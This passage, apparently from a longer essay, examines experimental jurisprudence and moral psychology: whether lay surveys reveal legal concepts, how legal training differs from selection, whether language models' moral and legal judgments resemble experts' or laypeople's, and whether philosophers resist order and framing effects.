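3. So the legal concept of causation is sensitive to motives.
4. So courts will find more readily that badly motivated drivers caused their accidents.

Step 2 is open to doubt, because the participants may have been misapplying a concept that has nothing to do with motives. Step 4 assumes that judges reason in court as people do in surveys. The largest gap is between steps 2 and 3. That inference works only if legal experts and ordinary people have the same concept of causation, and a study without legal experts gives no evidence that they do.

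The assumption looks false for consent. Roseanna Sommers asked people about Marvin, who agrees to ankle surgery only because his doctor lies and says that insurance will pay for it. Sixty-six percent of her participants said that he had consented. The standard view in legal scholarship is that deception about something that matters to the decision makes consent invalid. A researcher who inferred the law's concept of consent from the survey would have got it backwards. Sommers didn't make this mistake, and argued that the law should not simply adopt the ordinary concept.

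Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro argue for the missing premise, or something close to it, in the case of causation. Many events are necessary for a car accident, including the sale of the car, but courts hold people liable only if they were the "proximate cause" of the harm. Knobe and Shapiro review psychological findings that people pick out abnormal events, meaning unusual or wrong ones, as causes, and argue that this explains many American court decisions. Anthony Sebok, a tort scholar, replies that a legal doctrine called the risk rule explains them better. Under that rule, a careless person is liable only for the kind of harm that made her conduct careless. An adult who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on someone's toe.

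Sebok's objection assumes that ordinary people don't already think this way about causes, and *Experimental Jurisprudence* notes that a survey could test this assumption. If ordinary people don't hold the adult responsible for the broken toe, the legal and ordinary concepts of cause may be closer than he thinks. Researchers would have to give lawyers and ordinary people the same cases to find out whether lawyers follow the risk rule because they learned it or because it seems natural to everyone.

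Some also argue that the law *ought* to use ordinary concepts. The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, whom Tobia quotes, thinks the law is better when it "uses ordinary terms in ordinary ways", and citizens can more easily obey rules whose words mean what they seem to mean. This is a good reason to hope that the premise is true, but weak evidence for it, because legislatures and courts have often had other aims, and a definition that suits ordinary readers may not draw the distinctions a court needs.

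Better evidence comes from studies that put the same cases to professionals. *Experimental Jurisprudence* cites several in which experts and ordinary people responded similarly, including the French study of judges and the mayor's highway. So for some questions we can learn about lawyers from a lay sample, but we know this only because researchers also tested lawyers. Agreement on one effect also doesn't show agreement on the whole concept. Judges and laypeople could both call a graver harm more intentional and still disagree about how sure a person must be that a harm will follow to count as intending it.

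### Same concept or new one, born or made

Tobia contrasts the identity theory, on which experts and ordinary people share a concept, with the similarity theory, on which the legal concept resembles the ordinary one but differs from it. He largely sets aside the possibility that the two concepts are unrelated. Legal terms of art such as "parol evidence" have no everyday counterpart, but it would be very strange if the legal concept of a cause had nothing to do with the ordinary one.

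If lawyers answer some question differently from other people, the difference could come from training or from selection. Law school may have changed them, or the people who go to law school may already have been different. They might be more reflective, for example, or have different personalities. Tobia pairs selection with identity and training with similarity, but he acknowledges that each could go with the other, which gives four possible explanations.

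| | Lawyers use the ordinary concept | Lawyers use a related legal concept |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Careful people, who make fewer mistakes with it, become lawyers | Only people with enough reflective ability can grasp the legal concept, and they become lawyers |
| Training | Law school teaches people to make fewer mistakes with it | Law school teaches the legal concept |

The idea that law school merely reduces mistakes is more plausible than Tobia allows, at least for some concepts. He thinks that training is associated with a new concept, and that his data count against the simpler idea. *Experimental Jurisprudence* describes an experiment by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń in which Ms Russel owns a strawberry farm beside a river. After two years without a flood, she leaves the temporary barriers in storage and spends some of the money on the workers' kitchens instead. One group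 of participants read that the river stayed low. Another read that a storm nobody foresaw flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children. The second group gave clearly higher estimates of how likely a flood had been from an objective point of view. When participants saw both endings side by side, their estimates for the two did not differ significantly.

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people's concept of objective probability does not depend on how things turn out, and that those who saw only the deadly ending misapplied that concept. A law school could correct this mistake without teaching a new concept, just by getting students into the habit of asking what they would have said if the river had stayed low. Its graduates would then judge Ms Russel's case differently from the public while sharing the public's concept of probability.

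Tobia has a good reply in the case of intention. Someone who merely uses the everyday concept more carefully has no reason to answer differently when the question becomes a legal one, but the trained people in his study did. So if training is what set them apart, it probably taught some of them a separate legal concept of intention. His comparison of law students with other students supports the view that training made the difference, since both groups are at university and only one studies law. But students choose their subjects, so people who choose law may already have differed from the others.

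Kenneth Himma argues that hard questions about the nature of law require advanced academic training, partly because answering them takes practice with counterfactual cases. As *Experimental Jurisprudence* summarises it, Flanagan (2023) replies in *The burning armchair* that ordinary people can reason about counterfactuals from childhood. Flanagan adds that selection is a problem for legal philosophers too, since they may share an intuition only because people who have it are the ones who become legal philosophers.

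### When ordinary people are the right people to ask

A lay sample is the right one for many legal questions, because laypeople answer those questions in practice. American juries decide whether a defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, and the difference can matter a great deal in a homicide case. The sorting experiment by Shen and colleagues is therefore directly relevant to trials, regardless of how lawyers would have sorted the same stories. Jury instructions in the United States also leave jurors to apply their own understanding of consent. If most jurors think that a lie about insurance leaves consent intact, courts have a practical problem that a survey of law professors would not have revealed. Even so, a person who reads one paragraph alone at a computer is only roughly comparable to a juror, who hears days of evidence and argues with eleven other people.

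Lay samples are also suitable for disputes about ordinary meaning, because ordinary readers are the standard. Many American judges are textualists, who interpret a statute as an ordinary reader would understand it, and they often consult dictionaries to find that meaning. In earlier work, Tobia tested dictionaries and common methods of searching large collections of text against people's own use of words. Many dictionary definitions of "vehicle" would include an aeroplane, while the text searches suggest that an aeroplane falls outside the word's ordinary meaning. Both kinds of tool gave results that differed substantially from people's own usage. In 2024 a dissenting opinion in the United States Supreme Court cited a brief that summarised a survey of how ordinary Americans understand a certain kind of negative sentence. No survey of readers can settle whether statutes *should* mean what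 ordinary readers take them to mean.

Juries often decide whether someone took reasonable care, and many theorists tie the legal idea of reasonableness to the ordinary one. Christopher Jaeger found that ordinary people's judgments of what is reasonable depend on what they think most people do, not on whether a precaution is worth its cost. Tobia found that when people say how much notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering, a mixture of the average and the ideal predicts their answers better than either does alone. These results are good evidence of how jurors will use the word, but much weaker evidence of what the legal standard requires. Other studies find that ordinary people judge the same conduct less reasonable when it happens to end badly, and few lawyers would want negligence law to do the same.

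Laypeople are the wrong sample for studying points of law. Appeal judges, not jurors, decide whether "intentionally" in a statute covers a side effect that the defendant foresaw but did not want, whether a precedent applies, or whether the evidence was legally sufficient to convict. A researcher who wants to know how courts will answer these questions, or whether judges answer them well, has to study people who do that work. Where professional judges also decide the facts, lay samples are also much less relevant to trials.

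### How often researchers ask professionals

*Experimental Jurisprudence* says that most existing studies in the field examine laypeople, though it gives no count. It describes a fair number of exceptions. Holger Spamann and colleagues recruited judges from seven countries for a 55-minute simulation and recorded which documents they consulted before deciding. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues compared lawyers with laypeople in several countries on rules such as a ban on vehicles in the park. Both groups gave more weight to a rule's text than to its purpose, and lawyers did so more strongly. Later research produced the same shift towards the text in laypeople by paying them to coordinate their answers. Lawyers may therefore favour the text because they need to predict one another's decisions, not because they understand rules better.

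Law students often stand in for judges because they are easier to recruit. In one experiment they wrote judicial opinions, and some had only two minutes. Students have too much legal training to count as laypeople, but they lack the experience needed for a test of situation sense.

A researcher who recruits experts must still choose which ones. Legal positivism is, roughly, the view that what the law is depends on social facts and not on whether the law is morally good. In one survey 40% of philosophers accepted this view, and in another 74% of American law professors did. A researcher who had used the philosophers as the expert benchmark would have marked down most of the law professors.

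### Separating training from selection

The obvious way to separate training from selection is to test students before their first law class and again at graduation, alongside a comparison group who never study law. Suppose both groups rate how intentionally the mayor harmed the animals, from 1 to 7. The results might look like this, with invented averages.

| | At entry | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
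| Law students | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Comparison group | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The gap at entry, 0.2, is due to selection, because nobody has had legal training yet. The law students' average then falls by 0.7 and the comparison group's by 0.1, so the estimated effect of training is 0.6. A researcher who tested everyone only at the end would find a gap of 0.8 and could not tell how much of it was due to selection and how much to training.

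The accuracy of the estimate depends on the comparison group, which should consist of people whose judgments change as the law students' would have without law school. Ordinary undergraduates could serve, but applicants who narrowly missed a place would be better. If a law school filled its last places by lottery, the applicants who lost would be the best comparison of the three. Researchers would have to keep following students who drop out, since those who stay may differ from those who leave. They would also need new vignettes for each test so that participants could not repeat remembered answers.

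Researchers can track law students on a large scale. In *Development of Legal Expertise*, Glöckner, Towfigh and Traxler (2013) studied how legal expertise develops over one critical year of university training, with a sample size of 71,405. But the students were already advanced, so law schools had selected and taught them before the measurements began. Judges are harder to study this way because governments or voters select them again from among lawyers, often decades later. A difference between judges and law students could come from experience on the bench or from the kind of lawyer who gets appointed.

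The same study could also show what law school had taught if researchers asked about each case in both everyday and legal terms, and showed some of the comparison group the mild and severe versions side by side. If the law students' answers changed only on the legal questions, they had probably learned a new concept. If their answers to the everyday questions also changed, and came to match those of untrained people who saw both versions, they had probably learned to make fewer mistakes with the concept they already had.

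## Three hypotheses about whom AI models resemble

A language model's verdict on the mayor and his highway might match that of judges, that of people in a park, or neither. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested whether models answer such cases much as ordinary people do or differently. In a footnote, they add a third possibility, the "Expert AI" view, that models' answers most closely match those of experts.

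### The reasons for each

Almeida and colleagues base the "Expert AI" view on the fact that models already perform at an expert level in several fields. They speculate that models may have learned to distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. If so, a model answering a question about intention might draw more on criminal-law textbooks than on internet forum arguments. Developers also train chatbots to give careful answers, which may favour the considerations a professional would raise. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) offers some early support. On a test that scores moral reasoning by stages of development, GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students, while other models of the time roughly matched average adults or college students. But graduate students are not necessarily ethicists, and the test is about which considerations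 matter in a dilemma, so a high score doesn't show that a model reaches an ethicist's verdicts.

Training also gives a reason to expect models to resemble laypeople. People without legal or philosophical training wrote most of the text that models learn from. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. Many of these raters are laypeople too, and Almeida and colleagues expect the process, if anything, to make models more like ordinary people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an early comparison that seemed to support this view. Across 464 moral scenarios, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be perfect.

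Schröder and colleagues nevertheless think that models have their own pattern of judgment. They argue that models should handle new text well when its wording resembles their training text, but may not when similar wording has a different meaning. To test this, they changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the 464 scenarios. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". People rated this −2.94 on average, where negative numbers mean immoral. When "shame" became "shave", their average rose to 0.48. The average for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, went from −3.90 to −3.82. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research that found the opposite fault, in which models react to changes of wording that do not affect people's answers. A model with both faults would resemble neither experts nor laypeople.

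### Averages, effects and spread

Researchers can measure resemblance in three ways. They can compare averages, by how far apart they are or by how well they correlate across cases. They can compare effects, meaning how much answers change when a detail of the case changes. Or they can compare spread, usually with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average.

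A high correlation can hide large differences. If people's average answers on three cases are 3, 4 and 5, and a model's are 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model's answers change three times as much from case to case.

A model can also resemble laypeople on one measure and lawyers on another. Suppose laypeople, lawyers and a model rate, from 1 to 7, how negligent Ms Russel was when she left the flood barriers in storage. In each column, half the answers are about the version in which the river stays low, and half are about the version with the deadly flood. All the figures are invented.

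| | Laypeople | Lawyers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, river stays low | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Average, deadly flood | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Overall average | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Effect of the ending | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation within each version | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The model's overall average rating is much closer to the lawyers' than to the laypeople's. But the ending changes its ratings about as much as it changes laypeople's, and more than three times as much as it changes lawyers'. The spread of its ratings resembles neither group's. The ending's effect is better evidence of whom the model resembles than the average is, because lawyers are supposed to have learned to ignore the ending, while a low average may only mean that the model is lenient with everyone.

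Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. Here, d is about 0.7 for the laypeople and 4.7 for the model. The model looks about seven times as biased as the laypeople, mostly because its answers vary so little.

Without the lawyers' column, a researcher would know only that the model judges Ms Russel less harshly than laypeople do. That wouldn't show that it resembles lawyers, who might have been harsher than laypeople. In the case of Marvin's surgery, for example, most laypeople thought he had consented despite his doctor's lie, contrary to the standard legal view. A model that said he had consented in 95% of its answers would differ from the lay sample, but it would be even further from the lawyers than laypeople were.

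The three hypotheses make these predictions:

| | Like experts | Like ordinary people | A pattern of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Near the professionals' | Near the lay sample's | Far from both, or near different groups on different questions |
| Effects of irrelevant factors, such as order | As large as among professionals | As large as among laypeople | Larger or smaller than in both groups, or due to details that affect neither |
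| Effects of relevant factors, such as intention | As large as among professionals | As large as among laypeople | Too large, or missing where both groups see a difference |
| Variance | As wide as among professionals | As wide as among laypeople | Much narrower than in both groups |

The first two hypotheses make different predictions only where professionals and laypeople differ. If philosophers are as prone to order effects as everyone else, a model that shows the usual order effect could resemble either group. Almeida and colleagues gave similar reasons for not testing the "Expert AI" view. They thought it was unclear whether anyone has expertise in moral reasoning, and several of the best-known legal studies had sampled only laypeople.

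### Eight experiments on the models of 2023

Almeida and colleagues ran eight experiments on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2. Newer models have long since replaced all four, but the experiments still show how the three measures can give conflicting results. The researchers collected 100 responses per model for most experiments and compared them with human data from the original studies or from replications. Each number in the table is the correlation between a model's averages and people's.

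| Experiment | What participants judged | GPT-4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Whether Knobe's chairman acted intentionally | too few cases | too few cases |
| Deception | Whether misleading someone is forbidden, permissible or obligatory | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Moral foundations | How much values such as fairness, loyalty and purity matter | 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Rules | Whether someone broke a rule, given its text and its purpose | 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
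| Hindsight, one ending | How risky and blameworthy an act was | 0.84 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
| Hindsight, both endings | The same, after reading both outcomes | 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Consent | Whether someone's consent was valid | 0.58 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Causation | Whether a person caused an outcome | 0.68 | −0.01 to 0.40 |

Some comparisons leave out models that gave too few usable answers. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, for example, mostly failed to pick one of the options in the deception experiment. Not all the human participants were typical laypeople, since those in the rules experiment were taking an introductory law course at an Irish university.

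In most of the experiments, the factors that affected people's answers affected the models' too, often much more strongly. About a fifth of Knobe's original participants went against the majority in each version of the chairman story, but GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always gave the majority answer, calling the harm intentional and the help unintentional.

The hindsight experiments came from Kneer and Skoczeń's work on how a bad outcome changes people's judgments. When participants read only one outcome, the largest effect among people had a Cohen's d of 0.83, while the models' significant effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Almeida and colleagues attribute part of this exaggeration to the low variance of the models' answers. When participants read both outcomes, the effects on judgments of probability, recklessness and negligence became small among people and statistically undetectable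 for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. So GPT-4 looked more biased than laypeople when participants read one outcome, but less biased when they read both. Claude 2.1 still showed large effects on most of these judgments, and most of Llama 2's effects grew.

The models differed from people in the most expert-like way in the consent experiment. Some characters thought carefully before agreeing to something, some could have done so but didn't, and others were incapable of it. People judged the careless characters' consent at least as valid as the careful characters' consent, but all three models judged it less valid. The researchers who designed the experiment say the accepted view in philosophy, law and medical ethics is that consent must be autonomous to be valid, so the models' answers seem closer to the academic view.

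GPT-4's average consent ratings, however, were higher than people's, while Llama 2's were so low that even capable adults who had thought the matter through did not count as consenting. The two models differed from people in opposite directions, so they can't both have differed in the direction of experts' ratings. The study had no expert participants, so it can't show whether either did.

In judgments of causation, the model whose average judgments correlated best with people's still missed an effect that people show. In one story, a motion detector goes off if more than one person is in a room. Suzy has orders to be there at nine, Billy has orders to stay away, and both turn up. People call Billy more of a cause than they do when he is allowed in. If one person is enough to set off the detector, the effect reverses, and people call him less of a cause when he breaks the rule. GPT-4, the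 model with the highest correlation, treated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in both versions. Claude 2.1 showed the reversal, although its averages had no correlation with people's.

Almeida and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess models one kind of judgment at a time. They also suggest that some departures from human answers may be improvements, such as when a model avoids a human bias. They don't attribute those departures to expert-like reasoning, and their data couldn't have shown that such reasoning caused them.

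### Why a model's answers vary so little

The models' answers varied less than people's in almost all of these experiments. The exceptions included the consent experiment, where GPT-4's answers varied more than people's. Almeida and colleagues borrow the term "correct answer" effect for the extreme case, in which a model answers a debatable question as uniformly as people would answer an arithmetic problem. When they asked the models about their political views, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 called themselves moderate every time.

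One possible explanation is a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tried ten temperatures for each model and chose the one that came closest to the human spread. This helped, but Claude 3 and GPT-4o still had only about half the spread of the human sample. For two other models, the shortfall was not statistically significant.

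Models' answers also vary less than people's outside moral and legal cases. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with people on two questionnaires about work, and found that the typical model had 55% of the human standard deviation on one and 47% on the other. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), one model's median was 49% of the human standard deviation across a large collection of social-science experiments.

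Training probably explains some of the uniformity. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions varied less than people, while base models, which haven't had that training, answered more erratically. Base models also gave many more invalid answers, so the comparison is rough. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) adds that different developers use overlapping web data and similar methods, which may lead their models to give similar answers.

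The uniformity of models' answers is weaker evidence for the third hypothesis than it seems. *Beyond Averages* (2026) describes models as tending to give the most typical answer in each condition. A model that always gave the lay majority's answer would turn Knobe's 82% into 100%, exaggerating the effect even if the model had no special sensitivity to harm. Its verdicts would match those of most laypeople, but its answers would not vary as a group's answers do. It would be fairer to compare their spread with that of one person answering the same question many times.

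Effects that differ from people's in kind, as with GPT-4 and the motion detector, are better evidence of a separate pattern. It is less clear that models share one pattern. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models' ratings correlated at 0.72 on average with one another but only 0.47 with people's. But the 37 models in *Plausible but Not Valid* were about as similar to people as to one another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the size of those effects varied from model to model.

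### How personas and prompts change the resemblance

Researchers often tell a model to answer as a persona, such as a retired nurse or an experienced judge, and this can change which group the model resembles. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes "moral mimicry", in which a model's moral justifications follow whatever political identity the prompt suggests. A model that sounds like a judge when told to be one can imitate judges, but it may not resemble them by default. Similarly, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that most of the eight models it tested on a question about contracts came closer to laypeople than to legal professionals, but it had given the models personas, so they may not resemble laypeople by default.

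Personas also tend to be cruder than people. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes "persona collapse", in which a model takes a persona as a general direction and applies it to every question, including questions that people treat as separate. A model given the persona of a strict judge might be strict about intention, negligence and consent alike, while a real judge might be strict about one and lenient about another. Adding detail to the persona may not fix this. *Item-Mean Surrogates* argues that richer personas fail to reproduce individual people's answers.

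Almeida and colleagues gave the models no human persona, but told them that they were artificial intelligences reacting to vignettes on psychological scales and that they should not explain their reasoning. Other instructions might have produced different answers. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and the labels on the rating scale, and found that the effects of a rule's text and purpose were robust, while the effects of telling a model to answer quickly or slowly were much less so. A finding about whom a model resembles is therefore more convincing if it holds across several prompts, including ones with no persona, a lay persona and a professional persona.

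The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models tend to answer "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes". A model with this tendency would say no when asked whether the bystander should push the man in front of the trolley, and so would agree with most philosophers. To test whether the agreement is due only to this tendency, a researcher could ask whether the bystander should refrain from pushing him.

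## Whether philosophers resist irrelevant influences better than others

A model that shows the usual order effect could resemble either laypeople or philosophers, unless philosophical training protects against such influences. Defenders of philosophical expertise assume that it does, and since about 2011 several research groups have tested this assumption on philosophers.

### The order of the cases

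Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of moral cases to philosophers, to academics in other subjects and to people outside universities. The philosophers had graduate degrees, mostly from well-regarded departments, and 91 of them had a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics. One pair was the trolley switch and the push. Another compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, which raises the question of whether bad luck can make a person more blameworthy. A third compared snatching a drowning man's life vest with failing to offer him one.

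The table gives the share of each group who rated pushing the man and pulling the switch as equally good or bad.

| | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other subjects | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| All philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

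People who start with the push usually condemn it, and many then condemn the switch to match. People who start with the switch usually approve of it but don't then approve of the push. So the order mainly changes verdicts on the switch. The ethicists' 25-point shift was larger than the other groups' shifts, but the differences between groups were well within what chance could produce. The other pairs also produced order effects, which were about as large in philosophers as in other people. Schwitzgebel (2012) concedes in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, however, that the results on actions and omissions were messy.

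More worryingly, the order of the cases affected which principle philosophers accepted afterwards. At the end of the questionnaire, when they had read all the cases, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Anyone who answers "worse" accepts the doctrine of double effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. When the order of the drunk-driver cases pointed the same way as the order of the trolley cases, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among ethicists with doctorates, it was 62% against 29%. Schwitzgebel's simplest explanation is that skill in philosophy shows more in finding principles to justify verdicts already reached than in applying principles consistently.

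If he is right, reflective equilibrium is in trouble, because the order of a questionnaire can change the intuition and the principle together.

The order of cases may also have influenced philosophers' views on a larger scale. Michael Otsuka, commenting on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, recalled a suggestion he had published in 2008 that philosophers may judge it permissible to turn the trolley in Thomson's looping-track case only because they met that case alongside the ordinary switch. Otsuka showed undergraduates a case like the push and then a looping case, and most of those willing to give an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either. This was only a show of hands in one lecture course. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order in which authors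 present the cases and the views they defend.

### Time to think, and opinions held in advance

Philosophers who answer a web questionnaire might be answering carelessly, or might never have made up their minds about trolleys. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested these explanations in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were slightly different or worded differently, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone rated the switch and either the push or a "drop", in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. They then chose between rescue programmes in versions of the Asian disease problem.

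The order effect appeared again. Across all participants, 24% rated the push and the switch alike when the switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (Cohen's d = 0.62), while ratings of the push barely changed.

Framing made an even bigger difference. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble over the certain outcome. When the same options described how many would be saved, only 32% did. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%, so the philosophers' shift was slightly larger.

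Participants who were told to reflect spent about twice as long on the first trolley case (a median of 98 seconds, compared with 49), and fewer of them rated the two trolley cases alike (39%, compared with 54% of those who were not told to reflect). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that reflection made the order of the cases matter less.

Knowing the subject didn't reduce order effects either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with both trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the remaining philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the trolley cases alike when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say these results surprised them,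 and they remain inclined to think that the effects must fade at some level of expertise, although they couldn't find such a level.

The effect on principles, however, did not appear again. Among philosophers who saw the switch first, 59% supported the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and that only 66 of their philosophers took the version closest to the original without already knowing about this kind of research. They did find another influence on philosophers' principles. Of those who read about the trapdoor, 32% said that it is better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% of those who read about the push. So the evidence that philosophers adjust their principles to fit their verdicts is mixed,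 and much weaker than the evidence that order and framing change the verdicts.

### "You" or "Jim"

In a case by Bernard Williams, a visiting botanist comes across a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain says that if the botanist shoots one villager himself, the others can go free. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, asked 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers with doctorates whether the botanist is morally obliged to shoot. The botanist was "you" for half of the participants and "Jim" for the rest. Very few moral theories give the reader a different duty from Jim's, so this change in wording should not have affected the answers.

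Among the undergraduates, 19% said that "you" must shoot and 53% said that Jim must. The philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% saying that "you" must and 9% saying that Jim must. The same reversal appeared when 49 philosophers judged the trolley switch: 89% said that "you" may pull it and 64% said that "John" may. In an earlier study of undergraduates by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, the figures were 65% for "you" and 90% for "John".

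Tobia and colleagues consider whether the philosophers could have been responding to something relevant, perhaps because they trust their own motives more than Jim's. Anyone defending the philosophers on this ground would have to show both that they believe their own motives are more trustworthy and that this belief is true.

Another possibility is that the wording has no real effect. Only about thirty philosophers read each version of the botanist's story, so the gap between 36% and 9% depends on a handful of people. Tobia and other colleagues repeated the finding in a study that also seemed to show philosophers responding to the smell of a cleaning product. But a larger experiment by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found no effect of first-person wording on philosophers or laypeople, and they cite another failed replication. A defender of expertise can reasonably set the apparent wording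 effect aside.

Other researchers have studied personality instead of wording. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion predicts whether experts think people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. It is hard to think of a good argument that extraverts would notice and introverts would miss. But the study is about a theoretical question, so it leaves open whether personality matters as much for judgments about particular acts.

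### Five effects in one experiment

These studies covered only a few of the influences known to affect laypeople. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann therefore tested five at once, and registered their plan in advance. Their experts needed a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics. Of the volunteers, 639 did not qualify because they lacked the degree, and 563 because they lacked the background in ethics. Peter Singer and Daniel Dennett helped circulate the invitation on Twitter, so the volunteers were not a random sample of the profession. Horvath and Wiegmann then recruited an equal number of laypeople to match the experts.

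Each participant read five scenarios. In one, Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can draw it away by making a loud noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman swimming in its path. Some participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same statement with an ending that said the fisherman would be killed. All participants had already read that the noise would save the swimmers and lead to the fisherman's death.

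Horvath and Wiegmann call this effect Focus. Prospect is the framing effect from the Asian disease problem, and Perspective is the effect of first-person wording. Accounting comes from research on money. People who have lost a ten-dollar note on the way to the theatre will usually still buy a ticket, but those who have lost a ten-dollar ticket are more reluctant to buy another. Both groups have lost the same amount, but they seem to assign the loss to different mental accounts. A decoy is an extra option that is clearly worse than one of the others and makes that one look better.

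Earlier work had suggested that unattractive extra options affect ethical choices too. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis found in three sets of experiments that context can reverse people's choices when they must trade off the interests of different individuals or groups. In 2020, Wiegmann and colleagues reported that irrelevant options also influence moral philosophers.

In the table, "yes" means the wording or the extra option had a statistically significant effect on the usual two-sided test. "Weak" means the effect was significant only on a more lenient, one-sided test, which looks for a change in the predicted direction.

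| Effect | What changes | Ethicists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question mentions the people saved or the person killed | No | Yes |
| Prospect | Whether the options describe lives saved or deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting | Which mental account a loss seems to belong to | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Whether the reader or someone else acts | No | No |
| Decoy | Whether there is an extra, inferior option | Weak | Weak |

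Across the five scenarios combined, the changes significantly affected both groups. The effect was larger among laypeople, but not significantly so. Horvath and Wiegmann say the ethicists' clearest advantage was in Focus, because only laypeople responded significantly to whether the question mentioned saving or killing.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the groups hardly differ, if one result falls just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it. Comparing the groups directly is better, but five effects require five comparisons. Even if the groups did not really differ on any effect, five independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which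 here lowers it to 1%.

When Horvath and Wiegmann presented their results on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons and how secure the experts' smaller effects in Focus and Prospect were. Wiegmann replied that they had not corrected, since one could argue that the five effects were separate questions. He said that with a correction, the result for Prospect (originally p = 0.006) would remain significant but the result for Focus would not. He gave the p-value for Focus as 0.18, but presumably meant 0.018, since 0.18 would not have been significant even uncorrected.

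Schwitzgebel had asked about the difference between experts and laypeople, so these figures presumably measure that difference. If so, the ethicists' advantage is more secure for Prospect than for Focus. Prospect was the only effect that clearly swayed them, and although they were less susceptible to it than laypeople, they were far from immune. Wiegmann said he would still bet on the Focus result holding up, because other research has found the effect in laypeople and he would expect philosophers to resist it, though he admitted that he had once expected them to resist Prospect too.

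An advantage in Prospect is hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment, where philosophers resisted the same kind of framing no better than other academics did. Schwitzgebel wondered whether chance, the materials or the participants explained the discrepancy. One difference is the comparison group. If any advanced education helps a little, philosophers could do better than the public but no better than historians, which fits both results. Some evidence counts against this explanation, though. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a review of many framing experiments in which the type of participant made no significant difference, and a study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than students.

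One reader of the blog questioned whether the wording in the shark case is irrelevant, since "killed" may make people think of someone who intends to kill, and such people usually act wrongly. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests that Carl wants the fisherman dead. Laypeople who assume otherwise have misread the case, and ethicists who don't make that mistake would still have an advantage, if only in understanding what they read. That seems right, and understanding cases is also where an advantage is most plausible on Kauppinen's account.

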